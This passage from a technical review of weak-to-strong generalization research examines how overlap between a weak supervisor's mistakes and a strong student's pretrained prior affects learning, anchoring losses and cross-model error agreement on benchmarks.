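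The average PGR fell to 0.002 ± 0.003 with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss it was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8. The confidence loss gave a real improvement on several tasks, but its average PGR is well below the spread of 0.108.

This design may change the model's prior as well as how easily the model can imitate the supervisor's errors. A pretrained model has read many conversations in which one person agrees with another, so even before fine-tuning it may lean towards whatever verdict the prompt contains. If it does, the added sentence turns some correctable errors into shared ones, and anchoring the model to its original answers on these prompts would partly anchor it to the supervisor. Comparing the model's zero-shot answers with and without the sentence would measure this effect.

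### The confidence loss

The collapse from 0.8 to 0.046 makes sense given how the confidence loss works. Its formula is

L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, f̂),

where CE is cross-entropy, f is the student's probability, w is the weak label and f̂ is the student's own rounded answer. Over the first 20% of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. During this warm-up, the student learns mostly from the weak labels. If it has learned to repeat the supervisor by the end of the warm-up, the loss reinforces the repetition.

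The size of α determines which labels the student can overrule. Suppose the student's rounded answer is yes and the weak label gives yes a probability w below one half. The training target is (1 − α)w + α, which favours yes only if w > (0.5 − α)/(1 − α). With α = 0.75, the student overrules any label. With α = 0.5, it overrules any label that is not completely certain. With α = 0.2, w must be above 0.375, so the student can only overrule labels that are less than 62.5% confident.

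On the language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced overfitting. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the best true accuracy instead of the best accuracy on the weak labels added about 15 percentage points of PGR under ordinary training, but only about 5 under the confidence loss. In a few settings, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it was trained on.

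The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also helped little or hurt when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. In these cases, the student's own answers are less likely to be better than the supervisor's labels. Two simpler losses that push the student's probabilities away from 50% did badly when one class was much more common than the other.

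Later tests with smaller models found that the confidence loss had a much weaker effect. The research group EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to be informative. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test and 0.079 on a rank test). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly this scale.

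Yao and colleagues, in their work on the direction of the KL divergence, tried the loss on GPT-2 series models with a dataset of harmlessness preferences and saw a slight improvement. They kept α at 0.2 because their batches were small and the extra term could be unstable. By the arithmetic above, the student could therefore overrule only unconfident labels. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) studied whether properties such as robustness to unfamiliar data pass from a weak model to a strong one, with supervisors as small as 14 million parameters. Its students tended to get worse as the maximum α rose from 0 to 1.

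These results fit the idea that the loss helps when the student's own answers are more accurate than the labels, which is more likely with larger models. But they are weak evidence for it because the studies also differ in their tasks, batch sizes and values of α.

### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, whether measured by agreement or cross-entropy, and that overall agreement also fell with student size in chess and reward modelling. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when data are limited. Earlier research on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) also found that students often fail to match their teachers, even when they are large enough to do so.

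Larger students may also agree with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes because their priors are more accurate. On a yes-or-no question, a student that agrees with a wrong label is wrong itself, so its agreement with the supervisor's mistakes is its error rate on those questions. A larger model would make fewer of these errors even without training on weak labels. Suppose a small student agrees with 50% of the supervisor's mistakes after training and a large one with 35%. If they agreed with 50% and 25% before training, only the large student copied the supervisor. Measuring each model's agreement with the supervisor's mistakes before training would separate imitation from overlap that already existed.

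Copying a mistake also doesn't erase what the student knows. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on weak labels, then fitted a linear probe to its activations using true labels. The probe was 78% accurate on average, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model, so training on flawed labels had made the true answers easier to read from the activations. Some of the student's movement away from its pretrained state is therefore useful, and an anchor restrains that part too.

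### Trials of regularisation

Burns and colleagues tried several ways to limit how far fine-tuning moves the student, which should help if imitation is the problem. In preliminary trials, none gave a clear gain over plain fine-tuning. They tried a running average of weights, stronger weight decay, dropout (which discourages a model from fitting its training labels too closely), and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits updates to a few dimensions. Varying the number of dimensions in LoRA didn't help. They also tried LP-FT, which trains a linear probe on the frozen model before fine-tuning all the layers, so that large early updates don't damage the pretrained features. The running average pulls the student towards the pretrained prior only to the extent that the early weights still contribute to the average.

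They also tried a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, and they added random noise to the weak labels, hoping to make the errors harder to learn. The noise made the students worse at imitating the supervisor, especially early in training, but it didn't make them more accurate.

These trials provide little evidence about anchoring on easily imitated errors. Burns and colleagues note that their students already fit the weak labels poorly, and that regularisation could matter more where a student fits them well. Repeating the trials with the length-based labels and the prompts containing the supervisor's verdict would have been a natural test.

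EleutherAI tried methods that use the strong model's own predictions or activations. One used the trained student to relabel its training set and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, partly to keep the model closer to its prior. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement. Another method fitted probes to the strong model's activations, using the weak labels, and dropped the 10% of examples where the probe's prediction differed most from the label. A third trained the student on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's labels. The two probe methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

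EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. But the results would look the same if the prior shared most of the remaining mistakes, since each of these methods relies on the strong model for corrections. EleutherAI makes the related point that after many rounds of relabelling, the student might settle on whatever answer is most natural to it, even if that answer is unrelated to the task.

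### What each design varies

Yao and colleagues used pretraining snapshots as students, which varied the student's starting point while keeping the supervisor fixed. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families as the snapshots, and each student was a linear head on a frozen snapshot. Weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed for about the first 15 of the 154 Pythia snapshots. On harmlessness preferences, the accuracy of a linear probe on each Pythia snapshot explained about 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy after weak training.

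This shows that a better starting point helps, but not why. A later snapshot has better features and probably fewer wrong answers, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which questions it misses or whether the supervisor misses them too. A fresh linear head also discards the snapshot's own answers. In simulations with artificial data, Yao and colleagues set how far the student started from the truth, but not whether it started on the same side of the truth as the supervisor.

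| Design | Can the student learn the mistakes? | Does the prior make them too? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on some of the student's activations | Yes, exactly | Not controlled |
| Random flips | No | Only by chance |
| Longest or shortest examples flipped | Yes, from the length | Not controlled |
| Flips where the ceiling is least confident | Unclear | Probably more often than by chance |
| Flips where the ceiling is confidently right | Probably | Probably seldom |
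| Weak label in the prompt | Yes, by copying | Perhaps, if the model defers to the prompt |
| Snapshots from pretraining | Not controlled | Varies, but not measured by question |

Flipping labels at random is the only design that fixes the overlap between the label errors and the prior's errors at a known level. Because the flips are chosen without regard to the prior, they fall on its mistakes in proportion to its error rate, as in the independent case of the four-group calculation.

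Researchers who developed new methods have mostly changed the task rather than which labels are wrong. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project by Wen and colleagues, reports that the agents' best method, developed on chat preferences, reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. The supervisor's mistakes presumably differ between mathematics and code, but so do the student's prior, the questions and the ceiling.

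### The missing experiment

None of these designs uses the prior's own answers to decide which labels to make wrong. The closest is an audit in *SIMIT* (2026), which studies vision-language models that train themselves at test time on examples they generate. The audit measures how often the training labels are wrong, separately for questions the base model gets right and questions it gets wrong. The reasoning is that label noise unrelated to the input leaves the best solution unchanged up to substantial noise rates, whereas noise concentrated on the model's own errors reinforces them.

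A weak supervisor's error rates on the questions the prior misses and on those the prior gets right are more informative than error consistency. In the halfway case of the four-group calculation, these rates are 65% and 21%. In the nested case they are 100% and 12.5%. With the accuracies swapped they are 67% and 0%, so the two rates distinguish this case from the nested one. But the audit in *SIMIT* compares training methods that differ in more than their labels, so it can't isolate the effect of which labels are wrong.

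An experiment could isolate it by first recording the strong model's answers to, say, 10,000 questions with trusted labels, in the same format the anchor will use. Suppose the model gets 8,000 right. The experimenter then flips 3,000 of the true labels in every version of the training set and varies only how many of the flips fall on the 2,000 questions the model got wrong. If none do, every wrong label is correctable. If 600 do, the errors are independent, while 1,300 gives the halfway case and 2,000 the nested one. The questions, model, prior and label accuracy are the same in all four versions.

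The flips must be equally learnable in every version, but the questions the prior misses are probably harder on average and may cluster in certain subjects. The experimenter could make two copies of each version, one with flips chosen at random within each group and one with flips that follow a simple rule, such as the subject of the question. A probe trained on the student's activations would then show whether the flips are about equally predictable across versions. The versions will still differ in one way, which is the effect under study. On a question the prior misses, the flipped label matches what the model would have said anyway, so the student doesn't need to learn anything to reproduce it.

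The second variable is the strength of the anchor. For a KL penalty whose solution is an ordinary average, a simple calculation gives the range worth testing. Suppose the flipped label is a firm yes or no, and the prior gives the right answer a probability r above one half. The average of the label and the prior favours the right answer only if

λ > 1/(2r − 1),

which is 1.7 for r = 0.8 and 5 for r = 0.6. Below λ = 1, the anchor can't overturn a firm label, however confident the prior is, unless the student also generalises from other questions. A trial that stopped at λ = 1 could therefore miss most of the effect. Values of 0, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 would cover it.

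The four-group calculation predicts different results for the four versions. In the nested version, accuracy should rise with λ up to the prior's 80% and no further. In the version with no shared errors, the labels are right wherever the prior is wrong, so a moderate anchor could beat both sources, while a strong one would bring the student back down to 80%. The experimenter should also report accuracy separately on test questions the prior gets right and those it misses. An unanchored student might correct some of the prior's mistakes by generalising from correct labels on similar questions, and accuracy on the missed questions would show how much of that correction the anchor undoes. With 2,000 test questions, the prior misses only 400, so the 95% interval for accuracy on those is about 5 points either way. With 8,000 test questions, it is about 2.5 points.

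Planted errors may still be easier to handle than real ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a finding that BERT, an earlier language model, coped with synthetic label noise but performed substantially worse under realistic noise that depends on the input. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a benchmark for recognising names in text, where mistakes by experts, crowd workers and language models reduced performance considerably more than simulated ones did.

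A complementary experiment would keep a real supervisor's labels and change the prior. The Pythia and OLMo snapshots allow this without teaching the student any falsehoods. An experimenter could look for two snapshots with similar overall accuracy, one that shares many of the supervisor's mistakes and one that shares few, and train both on the same weak labels with the same anchors. Snapshots from a single pretraining run may make largely the same mistakes, though, so finding a suitable pair could require comparing different runs or model families.

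## Does overlap predict how much the student gains?

Researchers can also use ordinary pairs of models, without planting errors. They measure how much the two models' mistakes overlap before training, then check whether the students with the least overlap gain the most. Goel and colleagues did this with CAPA, their chance-adjusted similarity score. They found a strong relation, but most of it disappeared once they controlled for the initial accuracy gap between the two models.

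### The 180 training runs

Goel and colleagues used four weak models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three strong ones with 7 to 9 billion, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and phi families. They ran each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the yes-or-no language tasks from Burns and colleagues' study, for a total of 180 runs. For each task, they randomly split 10,000 training questions into two sets. They trained the weak model on one set with true labels, and the strong model on the other with the weak model's labels and the confidence loss. They measured similarity on 1,000 separate questions and accuracy on another 5,000.

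The student's starting accuracy was estimated by training a classifier head on the pretrained strong model, which is one way to measure the model's prior. The gain is the weakly trained student's accuracy minus this starting accuracy. PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy instead, so the two measures can differ a lot. A student that starts at 60%, learns from an 80% supervisor and ends at 80% has gained 20 points, but its PGR is 0.

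Across the runs, similarity and gain correlated at −0.85, so similarity accounted for about 72% of the variance in gain. Error consistency gave almost the same result, because CAPA's use of probabilities adds little on yes-or-no tasks.

### Allowing for the accuracy gap

Some of this correlation would appear even if complementary knowledge, meaning what one model has learned and the other hasn't, had no effect. A student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to learn from the labels. It also can't be very similar to the supervisor, because the share of examples on which two models disagree is at least the gap between their accuracies. With a supervisor at 80%, a student that starts at 78% can have an error consistency of up to 0.94, but one that starts at 60% can't exceed 0.55. If every student ended at its supervisor's accuracy, low similarity would still tend to go with large gains.

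Goel and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation between similarity and gain. This subtracts from each whatever a straight line can predict from the accuracy gap, then correlates what is left. The result was −0.35, which squares to 0.12, so similarity explains about 12% of the variance in gain that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

Similarity's contribution is probably much smaller as a share of the total variance in gain. Suppose the accuracy gap is equally strongly correlated with similarity and with gain. For the correlation between similarity and gain to fall from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for the gap, the gap's correlation with each must be about 0.88 in size. The gap would then explain 77% of the variance in gain, and similarity would add about 3 percentage points.

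The partial correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.01) if the 180 runs are independent, but they probably aren't. Goel and colleagues note that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between pairs of models on the same task. The 95% interval for the partial correlation would be −0.47 to −0.21 with 180 independent runs, and −0.74 to 0.22, which includes zero, with 15, one for each task. The real uncertainty is somewhere between the two. The original correlation of −0.85 would still be clearly negative with 15 independent runs (95% interval −0.95 to −0.60).

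The choice of models also matters. Goel and colleagues first tried three more weak models and dropped them because some of their students lost accuracy in training. On those tasks the student was more accurate than its supervisor before training, so anchoring can help most there.

### When the supervisor starts ahead

The averages over the runs they kept are as follows.

| | Average accuracy | Points above the student's start |
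|---|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% | 0 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Strong ceiling (true labels) | 86.3% | 11.2 |
| Supervisor or ceiling model right | 89.2% | 14.1 |

The student ended 3.3 points above its supervisor, out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 0.46. Averaged over the 12 pairs, the untrained student was less accurate than the supervisor on every task.

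Holding the student to its starting answers would therefore lower its accuracy. A student that always followed the prior would score 4.1 points below its supervisor and 7.4 points below a student trained on weak labels without an anchor. An anchor that switches a fixed fraction of all disagreements to the prior's answer loses that fraction of 4.1 points, regardless of how much the mistakes overlap.

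A selective anchor could still help. By the four-group calculation, it helps if the fraction of C (questions only the supervisor gets wrong) that it corrects is more than H/C times the fraction of H (questions only the prior gets wrong) that it spoils. Goel and colleagues' averages determine how selective the anchor must be at each level of overlap between supervisor and prior, but they don't determine the overlap itself.

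| | Independent mistakes | Halfway | Supervisor's mistakes nested in the prior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5.2% | 13.0% | 20.8% |
| Only the supervisor wrong (C) | 15.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Only the prior wrong (H) | 19.7% | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| Selectivity needed (H/C) | 1.26 | 1.53 | No anchor can help |

This applies to anchors that hold the student to the prior's answers. The same strong models reached 86.3% after training on true labels, so their pretrained features contained information that their starting answers did not reflect. Penalizing drift in the hidden states, as Le and colleagues did in reward modelling, could preserve those features without preserving the answers.

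### Which questions the student gets right

Goel and colleagues also sorted the questions into four groups by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model answered correctly, and measured the student's accuracy in each. The group sizes in the table come from subtracting the average accuracies above.

| | Share of test questions | Student's accuracy on test questions | Student's accuracy on training questions |
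|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 10.0% | 71.9% | 56.4% |
| Only the ceiling model wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% | 59.0% |
| Both wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% | 8.8% |

Where only the supervisor was wrong, the student's correct answers must have come from the strong model itself, which Goel and colleagues call elicitation. They attribute the 42.2% accuracy in the third group to knowledge the student picked up from its supervisor. Weighted by group size, elicitation accounts for about 7.2 points of the student's overall accuracy, and knowledge from the supervisor accounts for about 1.2.

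More than half of the student's remaining mistakes are on questions that both the supervisor and the ceiling model miss. These questions make up 10.8% of the test, and the student misses about 88% of them, or 9.5% of the whole test. The ceiling model also makes 52% of the supervisor's mistakes. Because the ceiling model was fine-tuned on true labels, these aren't quite shared errors as defined here. But the strong model still makes them after correct training, so its prior probably makes many of them too.

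Weighting the group accuracies by group size gives 83.9%, not the 82.5% that the students achieved, probably because Goel and colleagues averaged the accuracies over tasks without weighting them by the number of questions in each group. The contributions above are therefore approximate.

Some of the correct answers in the last two groups could be due to chance. Goel and colleagues suggest that much of the 12.2% in the group both models miss comes from the 11% of predictions that change when a model is trained on a different random half of the data. These changes might also explain the 42.2% in the other group. If a second copy of the ceiling model had the same accuracy but changed 11% of the answers, half of the changes would be from wrong to right. That would correct 5.5 of the 13.7 points of error, or 40% of the first copy's mistakes, without any help from a supervisor. The true rate for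 the strong models is probably lower, since the student corrected only about 18% of the ceiling model's mistakes overall. Scoring a second ceiling model on the same four groups would show how many correct answers to expect by chance.

The same problem affects the revised ceiling of 89.2%. Goel and colleagues argue that the usual strong ceiling is too low because a student could combine what the strong model knows with what only the supervisor knows. Their new ceiling is the score of a perfect referee who picks between the supervisor's answer and the ceiling model's answer to each question. But this referee would outscore any two models that err on different questions, even if neither knows anything special. With an 11% change rate, a referee choosing between two copies of the strong model would score about 91.8%. The extra 2.9 points therefore don't establish that the supervisor knows anything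 the strong model doesn't, and a student has no referee to tell it which answer is right.

### Falling back on unseen questions

The students followed their supervisors more closely on questions they had trained on than on new ones. On questions where the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed, the student gave the supervisor's answer as follows.

| | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
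| Supervisor right, ceiling model wrong | 59% | 42% |
| Supervisor wrong, ceiling model right | 44% | 28% |

Goel and colleagues interpret this as the student falling back on its initial prior when it sees a new question. The loss pushes the student towards the label on each training question, but its answer to a new question depends only on the patterns it learned from those labels and on the pretrained model. Goel and colleagues compared the student with the ceiling model, so they didn't test whether it returned to its original answers. It can't have returned to them entirely, because it ended up 7.4 points more accurate than it started.

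The fallback affects correct and wrong labels about equally, making the student about 17 points less likely to follow a correct label and about 16 points less likely to follow a wrong one. It still helps because the ceiling model is right more often than the supervisor when the two disagree, on 10.0% of the test questions against 2.9%. If the strong model shared more of its supervisor's mistakes, the same fallback would correct fewer of them.

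Strong models differ in how much they fall back on their pretrained prior. Averaged over the four supervisors, Qwen2.5 7B avoided the supervisor's mistake on 74% of the questions where only the supervisor was wrong, compared with 70% for Gemma 2 9B. But Qwen also ignored more of the supervisor's correct labels. It used the supervisor's answer on 38% of the questions where only the ceiling model was wrong, compared with 47% for Gemma.

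### Disagreement after training

Goel and colleagues contrast CAPA, which they use to predict the student's gain before training, with the misfit, the disagreement between the student and its labels after training. CAPA requires some true labels. In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, the misfit roughly equals the student's gain. Charikar and colleagues note in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that Burns and colleagues had seen gains grow with disagreement in experiments.

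On yes-or-no questions, the student's gain over its supervisor is the share of questions where it rejects a wrong label minus the share where it rejects a correct one. Based on the group accuracies above, the students rejected the supervisor's answer on about 12% of the test questions, with about 8.5 points being corrections and 3.8 points new mistakes. If the same number of disagreements had been split evenly between corrections and new mistakes, the students would have gained nothing.

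A low misfit can mean that the labels were good or that the student shared their mistakes. High similarity before training is ambiguous in the same way unless the developer also knows both models' accuracies.

### Predicting from the models' representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, propose a predictor that needs neither true labels nor a trained student. They run n unlabelled questions through both pretrained models and keep the main directions in which each model's internal representations vary. For each model they compute

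P = K (K + βI)⁻¹,

where K is the n-by-n matrix of inner products between the questions' representations, divided by n, I is the identity matrix and β represents regularisation. Multiplying a list of labels by P keeps roughly the part that the model can learn easily. The predictor is the size of P_s(I − P_w), where s stands for the strong model and w for the weak one. It is large when the strong model can easily learn something that the weak model can't.

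Xue and colleagues varied the supervisor while keeping the strong model and the task fixed. In their largest test with language models, 28 smaller models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and commonsense reading comprehension. They also tested 22 text-embedding models and 150 small models that predict properties of molecules. In all three settings, students had higher error when the predictor was larger. Among the smaller language models, size did not predict the student's error well, but the new predictor still did.

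This appears to contradict Goel and colleagues, who found that students gain more when the two models are less alike. But Xue and colleagues measure only what the supervisor lacks. In one of their examples, the student has a feature equal to the true answer, and the supervisor's feature mixes the true answer with random noise. The supervisor's squared error is 0.4. The student fits the supervisor's labels almost perfectly during training, but its error on new data is only 0.16. The supervisor underestimates the true signal by 40%, and the student copies this error, which contributes 0.4² = 0.16. The other 0.24 of the supervisor's error comes from the noise. The student has no general feature for the noise, so it memorises it on the training data and doesn't reproduce it on new data.

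Differences between the two models can therefore have opposite effects on the student. The student can easily filter out noise that only the supervisor has, but knowledge that only the student has is missing from the labels. Similarity scores don't distinguish these two kinds of difference. The theorems also support this distinction. Liu and colleagues prove that when both models can represent the truth, the student gains more as its features become less like the supervisor's. Wu and colleagues show that when the supervisor can't represent part of the truth, the student learns to leave that part out, even if it could have learned it from true labels.

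The outcomes also differ, since Xue and colleagues predict the student's final error, while Goel and colleagues predict its improvement from its starting point. A supervisor whose representations lack useful information will often be less accurate, so Xue and colleagues' predictor may partly estimate the supervisor's accuracy. It also can't detect a misconception that both models represent equally well, because the supervisor then isn't missing any information that the student has.

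Li and Cai give a theoretical reason to doubt that a score based only on the supervisors' errors can predict the student's gain well. Suppose a developer knows the size of every supervisor's error and how much each pair of errors overlaps. If the combined weak labels have a squared error of 5 and the student would have an error of 1 after training on true labels, its error after weak training can be anywhere from 1 to 6, depending on how much of the supervisors' error its features can express. Their theorem covers only linear students without a prior, and the overlap in it is between supervisors' errors, not between those errors and a student's prior.

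### Overlap within the data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) uses "overlap" in a different sense, to describe questions that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can learn, and a hard one, which only the strong model can learn. The weak model can label such a question correctly from the easy pattern, and the strong student can then learn the hard pattern from that label. Shin and colleagues prove that the student's gain depends on the share of these questions, which they call overlap density, and give an algorithm for finding them and choosing between sources of data.

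More overlap in this sense is good, but more overlap between mistakes is bad. A set of questions could have a lot of both, for example if the easy pattern usually gives the right answer but the supervisor and the prior share a misconception about the questions where it doesn't.

One of the methods Wen and colleagues' AI agents developed is also called Overlap Density. It keeps the half of the training data whose weak labels best fit the strong model's representations, and it reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences. Its tests of fit include whether a probe can predict the label from those representations and whether similar examples have the same label. These tests should remove random mistakes, but a supervisor's mistake that follows a pattern the student can represent would easily pass them.

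### Replications with open models

The student usually beats its supervisor in replications with openly available models, but the size of the gain varies. Goel and colleagues reused code from EleutherAI, whose student beat its supervisor on every informative dataset. On the four uninformative ones, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all almost perfect. EleutherAI scored the models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. This score doesn't depend on the threshold a model uses to separate yes from no, so a shared tendency to say yes too often wouldn't change it if the ranking stayed the same.

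Wen and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 chat model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Most of the existing methods they tried had a PGR of around 0.2 on their chat, mathematics and coding tests, less than half the figure implied by Goel and colleagues' averages. They designed their tests to be hard to solve with shortcuts. For example, each difficulty level of the coding test had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Each task also had a second test set that differed from the training data, such as harder coding problems.

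Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that the prior's accuracy matters. One of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot answers, which were much less accurate on code. The C and H calculation predicts this failure for an anchor to a weak prior, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prior's accuracy from the effect of its overlap with the supervisor.

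### Limits of comparing model pairs

Goel and colleagues say they established correlation but not causation. To test this, they would need a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem.

Their correlation is also mainly between tasks, because they fitted a line for each pair of models through its results on the 15 tasks. A developer could use that relation to guess which tasks a student will improve on, but not to choose a supervisor for a particular task. Within a task, the relation could reverse. Two models may be dissimilar on an unfamiliar task because the student starts near chance and has plenty to learn. On a familiar task, one supervisor may be less similar to the student than another because it is worse, and choosing it would reduce the gain. Xue and colleagues' design, with a fixed task and many supervisors,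 is better suited to choosing a supervisor.

None of the 180 runs varied the strength of an anchor. All of them used the confidence loss, which EleutherAI found to have at most a small effect at this scale. The correlation therefore concerns how much students gain from weak labels, not how much more they gain when an anchor holds them near their prior. To test the effect of anchoring, researchers could repeat the runs with and without an anchor, record C and H for each, and check whether C and H predict the difference in accuracy.

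## How often language models, and people, make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues' 180 training runs covered only 12 pairs of models. Several larger surveys compare existing models' answers to public test questions, which indicates how much a developer should expect two models' mistakes to overlap. These comparisons are only a stand-in for the overlap between a weak supervisor and a strong student's pretrained prior, because developers had already tuned many of the surveyed models to follow instructions.

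### The two largest surveys

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face data covered 349 openly available models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, covered 71 open and proprietary models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Models choosing among the wrong options at random would agree 13% and 33% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than that.

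For anchoring, the share of all questions on which two models make the same mistake is more useful. It can be calculated from two averages that Kim and colleagues report for models of average accuracy from different developers. On Helm, two such models give the same answer to 69% of all questions, and to 24% of the questions that at least one of them misses. If u is the share that at least one misses, the two agree on 1 − u + 0.24u of all questions, so u is 0.41 and they make the same mistake on 0.24u, or about 10%, of all questions. On Hugging Face, where the two averages are 48% and 24%, the same calculation gives about 16%.

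| Share of all questions | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 32% | 59% |
| Exactly one wrong | 27% | 25% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 16% | 10% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 24% | 7% |

These figures are approximate because they treat averages over many pairs as if they described one pair. On Helm, each model in the pair would miss about 29% of the questions. Of the questions one model missed, the other would get 43% right, give the same wrong answer to 34%, and give a different wrong answer to 23%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 8% of all questions, half the figure in the table. On Hugging Face, where the questions are harder, the other model would get only 25% of the missed questions right and would give the same wrong answer to 30%.

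### Agreement grows with accuracy

More accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models from different developers choose the same wrong answer on 74% of the questions they both miss if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and on 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. The effect is smaller on Hugging Face, with 45% for two accurate models and 39% for two inaccurate ones.

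Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They compared 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, all released by their original developers, on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's similarity to the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, overall and within individual subjects.

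Some of that rise could come from confidence, which raises CAPA. But Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity scores, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of it. Their comparison also covers only models of similar accuracy, while weak-to-strong training pairs models of very different accuracy.

### Why larger students still copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes. This is compatible with these surveys because the findings concern different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues measured agreement only on questions that both models miss, while Burns and colleagues looked at every question the supervisor missed. A larger student gets more of those questions right, so it repeats fewer mistakes, even if it agrees with the supervisor more often on the questions it still misses.

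Kim and colleagues' Helm regressions show both effects at once. The table applies the earlier calculation to models one standard deviation below average accuracy (about 60%) and one standard deviation above it (82% to 85%).

| | Two weaker models | Weaker supervisor, stronger student | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both are wrong | 52% | 57% | 74% |
| Supervisor's mistakes that the other model gets right | 38% | 62% | 39% |
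| Supervisor's mistakes that the other model repeats exactly | 32% | 22% | 45% |
| Supervisor's mistakes where the other model errs differently | 30% | 16% | 16% |

When a student and its supervisor are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 52% of the time if the student is as weak as the supervisor, and 57% of the time if it is stronger. But the stronger student repeats a smaller share of the supervisor's mistakes, 22% instead of 32%. These are fitted averages, and Burns and colleagues' language tasks had only two possible answers, so the percentages don't apply directly to those tasks.

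The designs also differ in other ways. The surveys mostly compare finished models that had not trained on each other's labels. Burns and colleagues measured students after training them on the supervisor's labels, with very wide gaps in pretraining compute between the two. Kim and colleagues found that the more two models differ in size, the less they agree when both are wrong, by about 2 points for each standard deviation of difference in size.

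The last column of the table matters for anchoring a strong student whose supervisor is nearly as capable. The student's prior could correct 39% of such a supervisor's mistakes, compared with 62% for the weaker supervisor. A better supervisor gives fewer wrong labels, but a larger share of them are shared errors.

### Questions that nearly every model misses

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models' recorded answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Every pair of models had at least 994 questions that both missed, with a median of about 4,600. On those questions, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, by at least 3 standard deviations and a median of 13.

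With thousands of questions, even a small excess of agreement over chance can produce a score of 13. A pair with the median score and the median number of joint mistakes would agree only about 6 percentage points more often than chance. Kim and colleagues found an excess of 29 points on Hugging Face's similar ten-option questions. The two studies used different models and different records of their answers, so the size of the excess seems to depend heavily on these details.

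All 37 models missed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions. If they had picked their wrong answers at random, an average of about 23% of them would have chosen the most common one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, so almost all the models gave the same wrong answer on some of these questions, while their answers varied widely on others.

On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. So when nearly all models disagree with the key, the cause is probably a bad question rather than a widespread misconception. But these were only 7 of the 160 questions, and Bradley notes that the key is usually right.

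*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions reviewed by legal experts. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%. There were 95 questions that every model answered correctly and 5 that every model missed. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which Manrique and colleagues attribute to shared misconceptions.

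They also examined the ten hardest questions and gave a likely cause for each. Two required a document that the prompt did not include, and two had "both" or "none of the above" as the correct answer. One depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended, and one had an option that contradicted itself. They classed the other four as ambiguous, disputed among lawyers, dependent on recent or subtle rules, or specific to one case. They did not list a popular false belief as the cause for any of the ten, but the causes could differ for the far more numerous questions that only some models missed.

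### What chance would produce

Several of the high agreement figures need a higher baseline than they first seem to. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%. The 15 models' accuracies imply that, on average, between five and six models failed on each question that anyone missed. If five models chose at random among three wrong options, an average of 56% of their choices would fall on the most popular one. The 87% is well above 56%, but the gap is smaller than the gap from one third.

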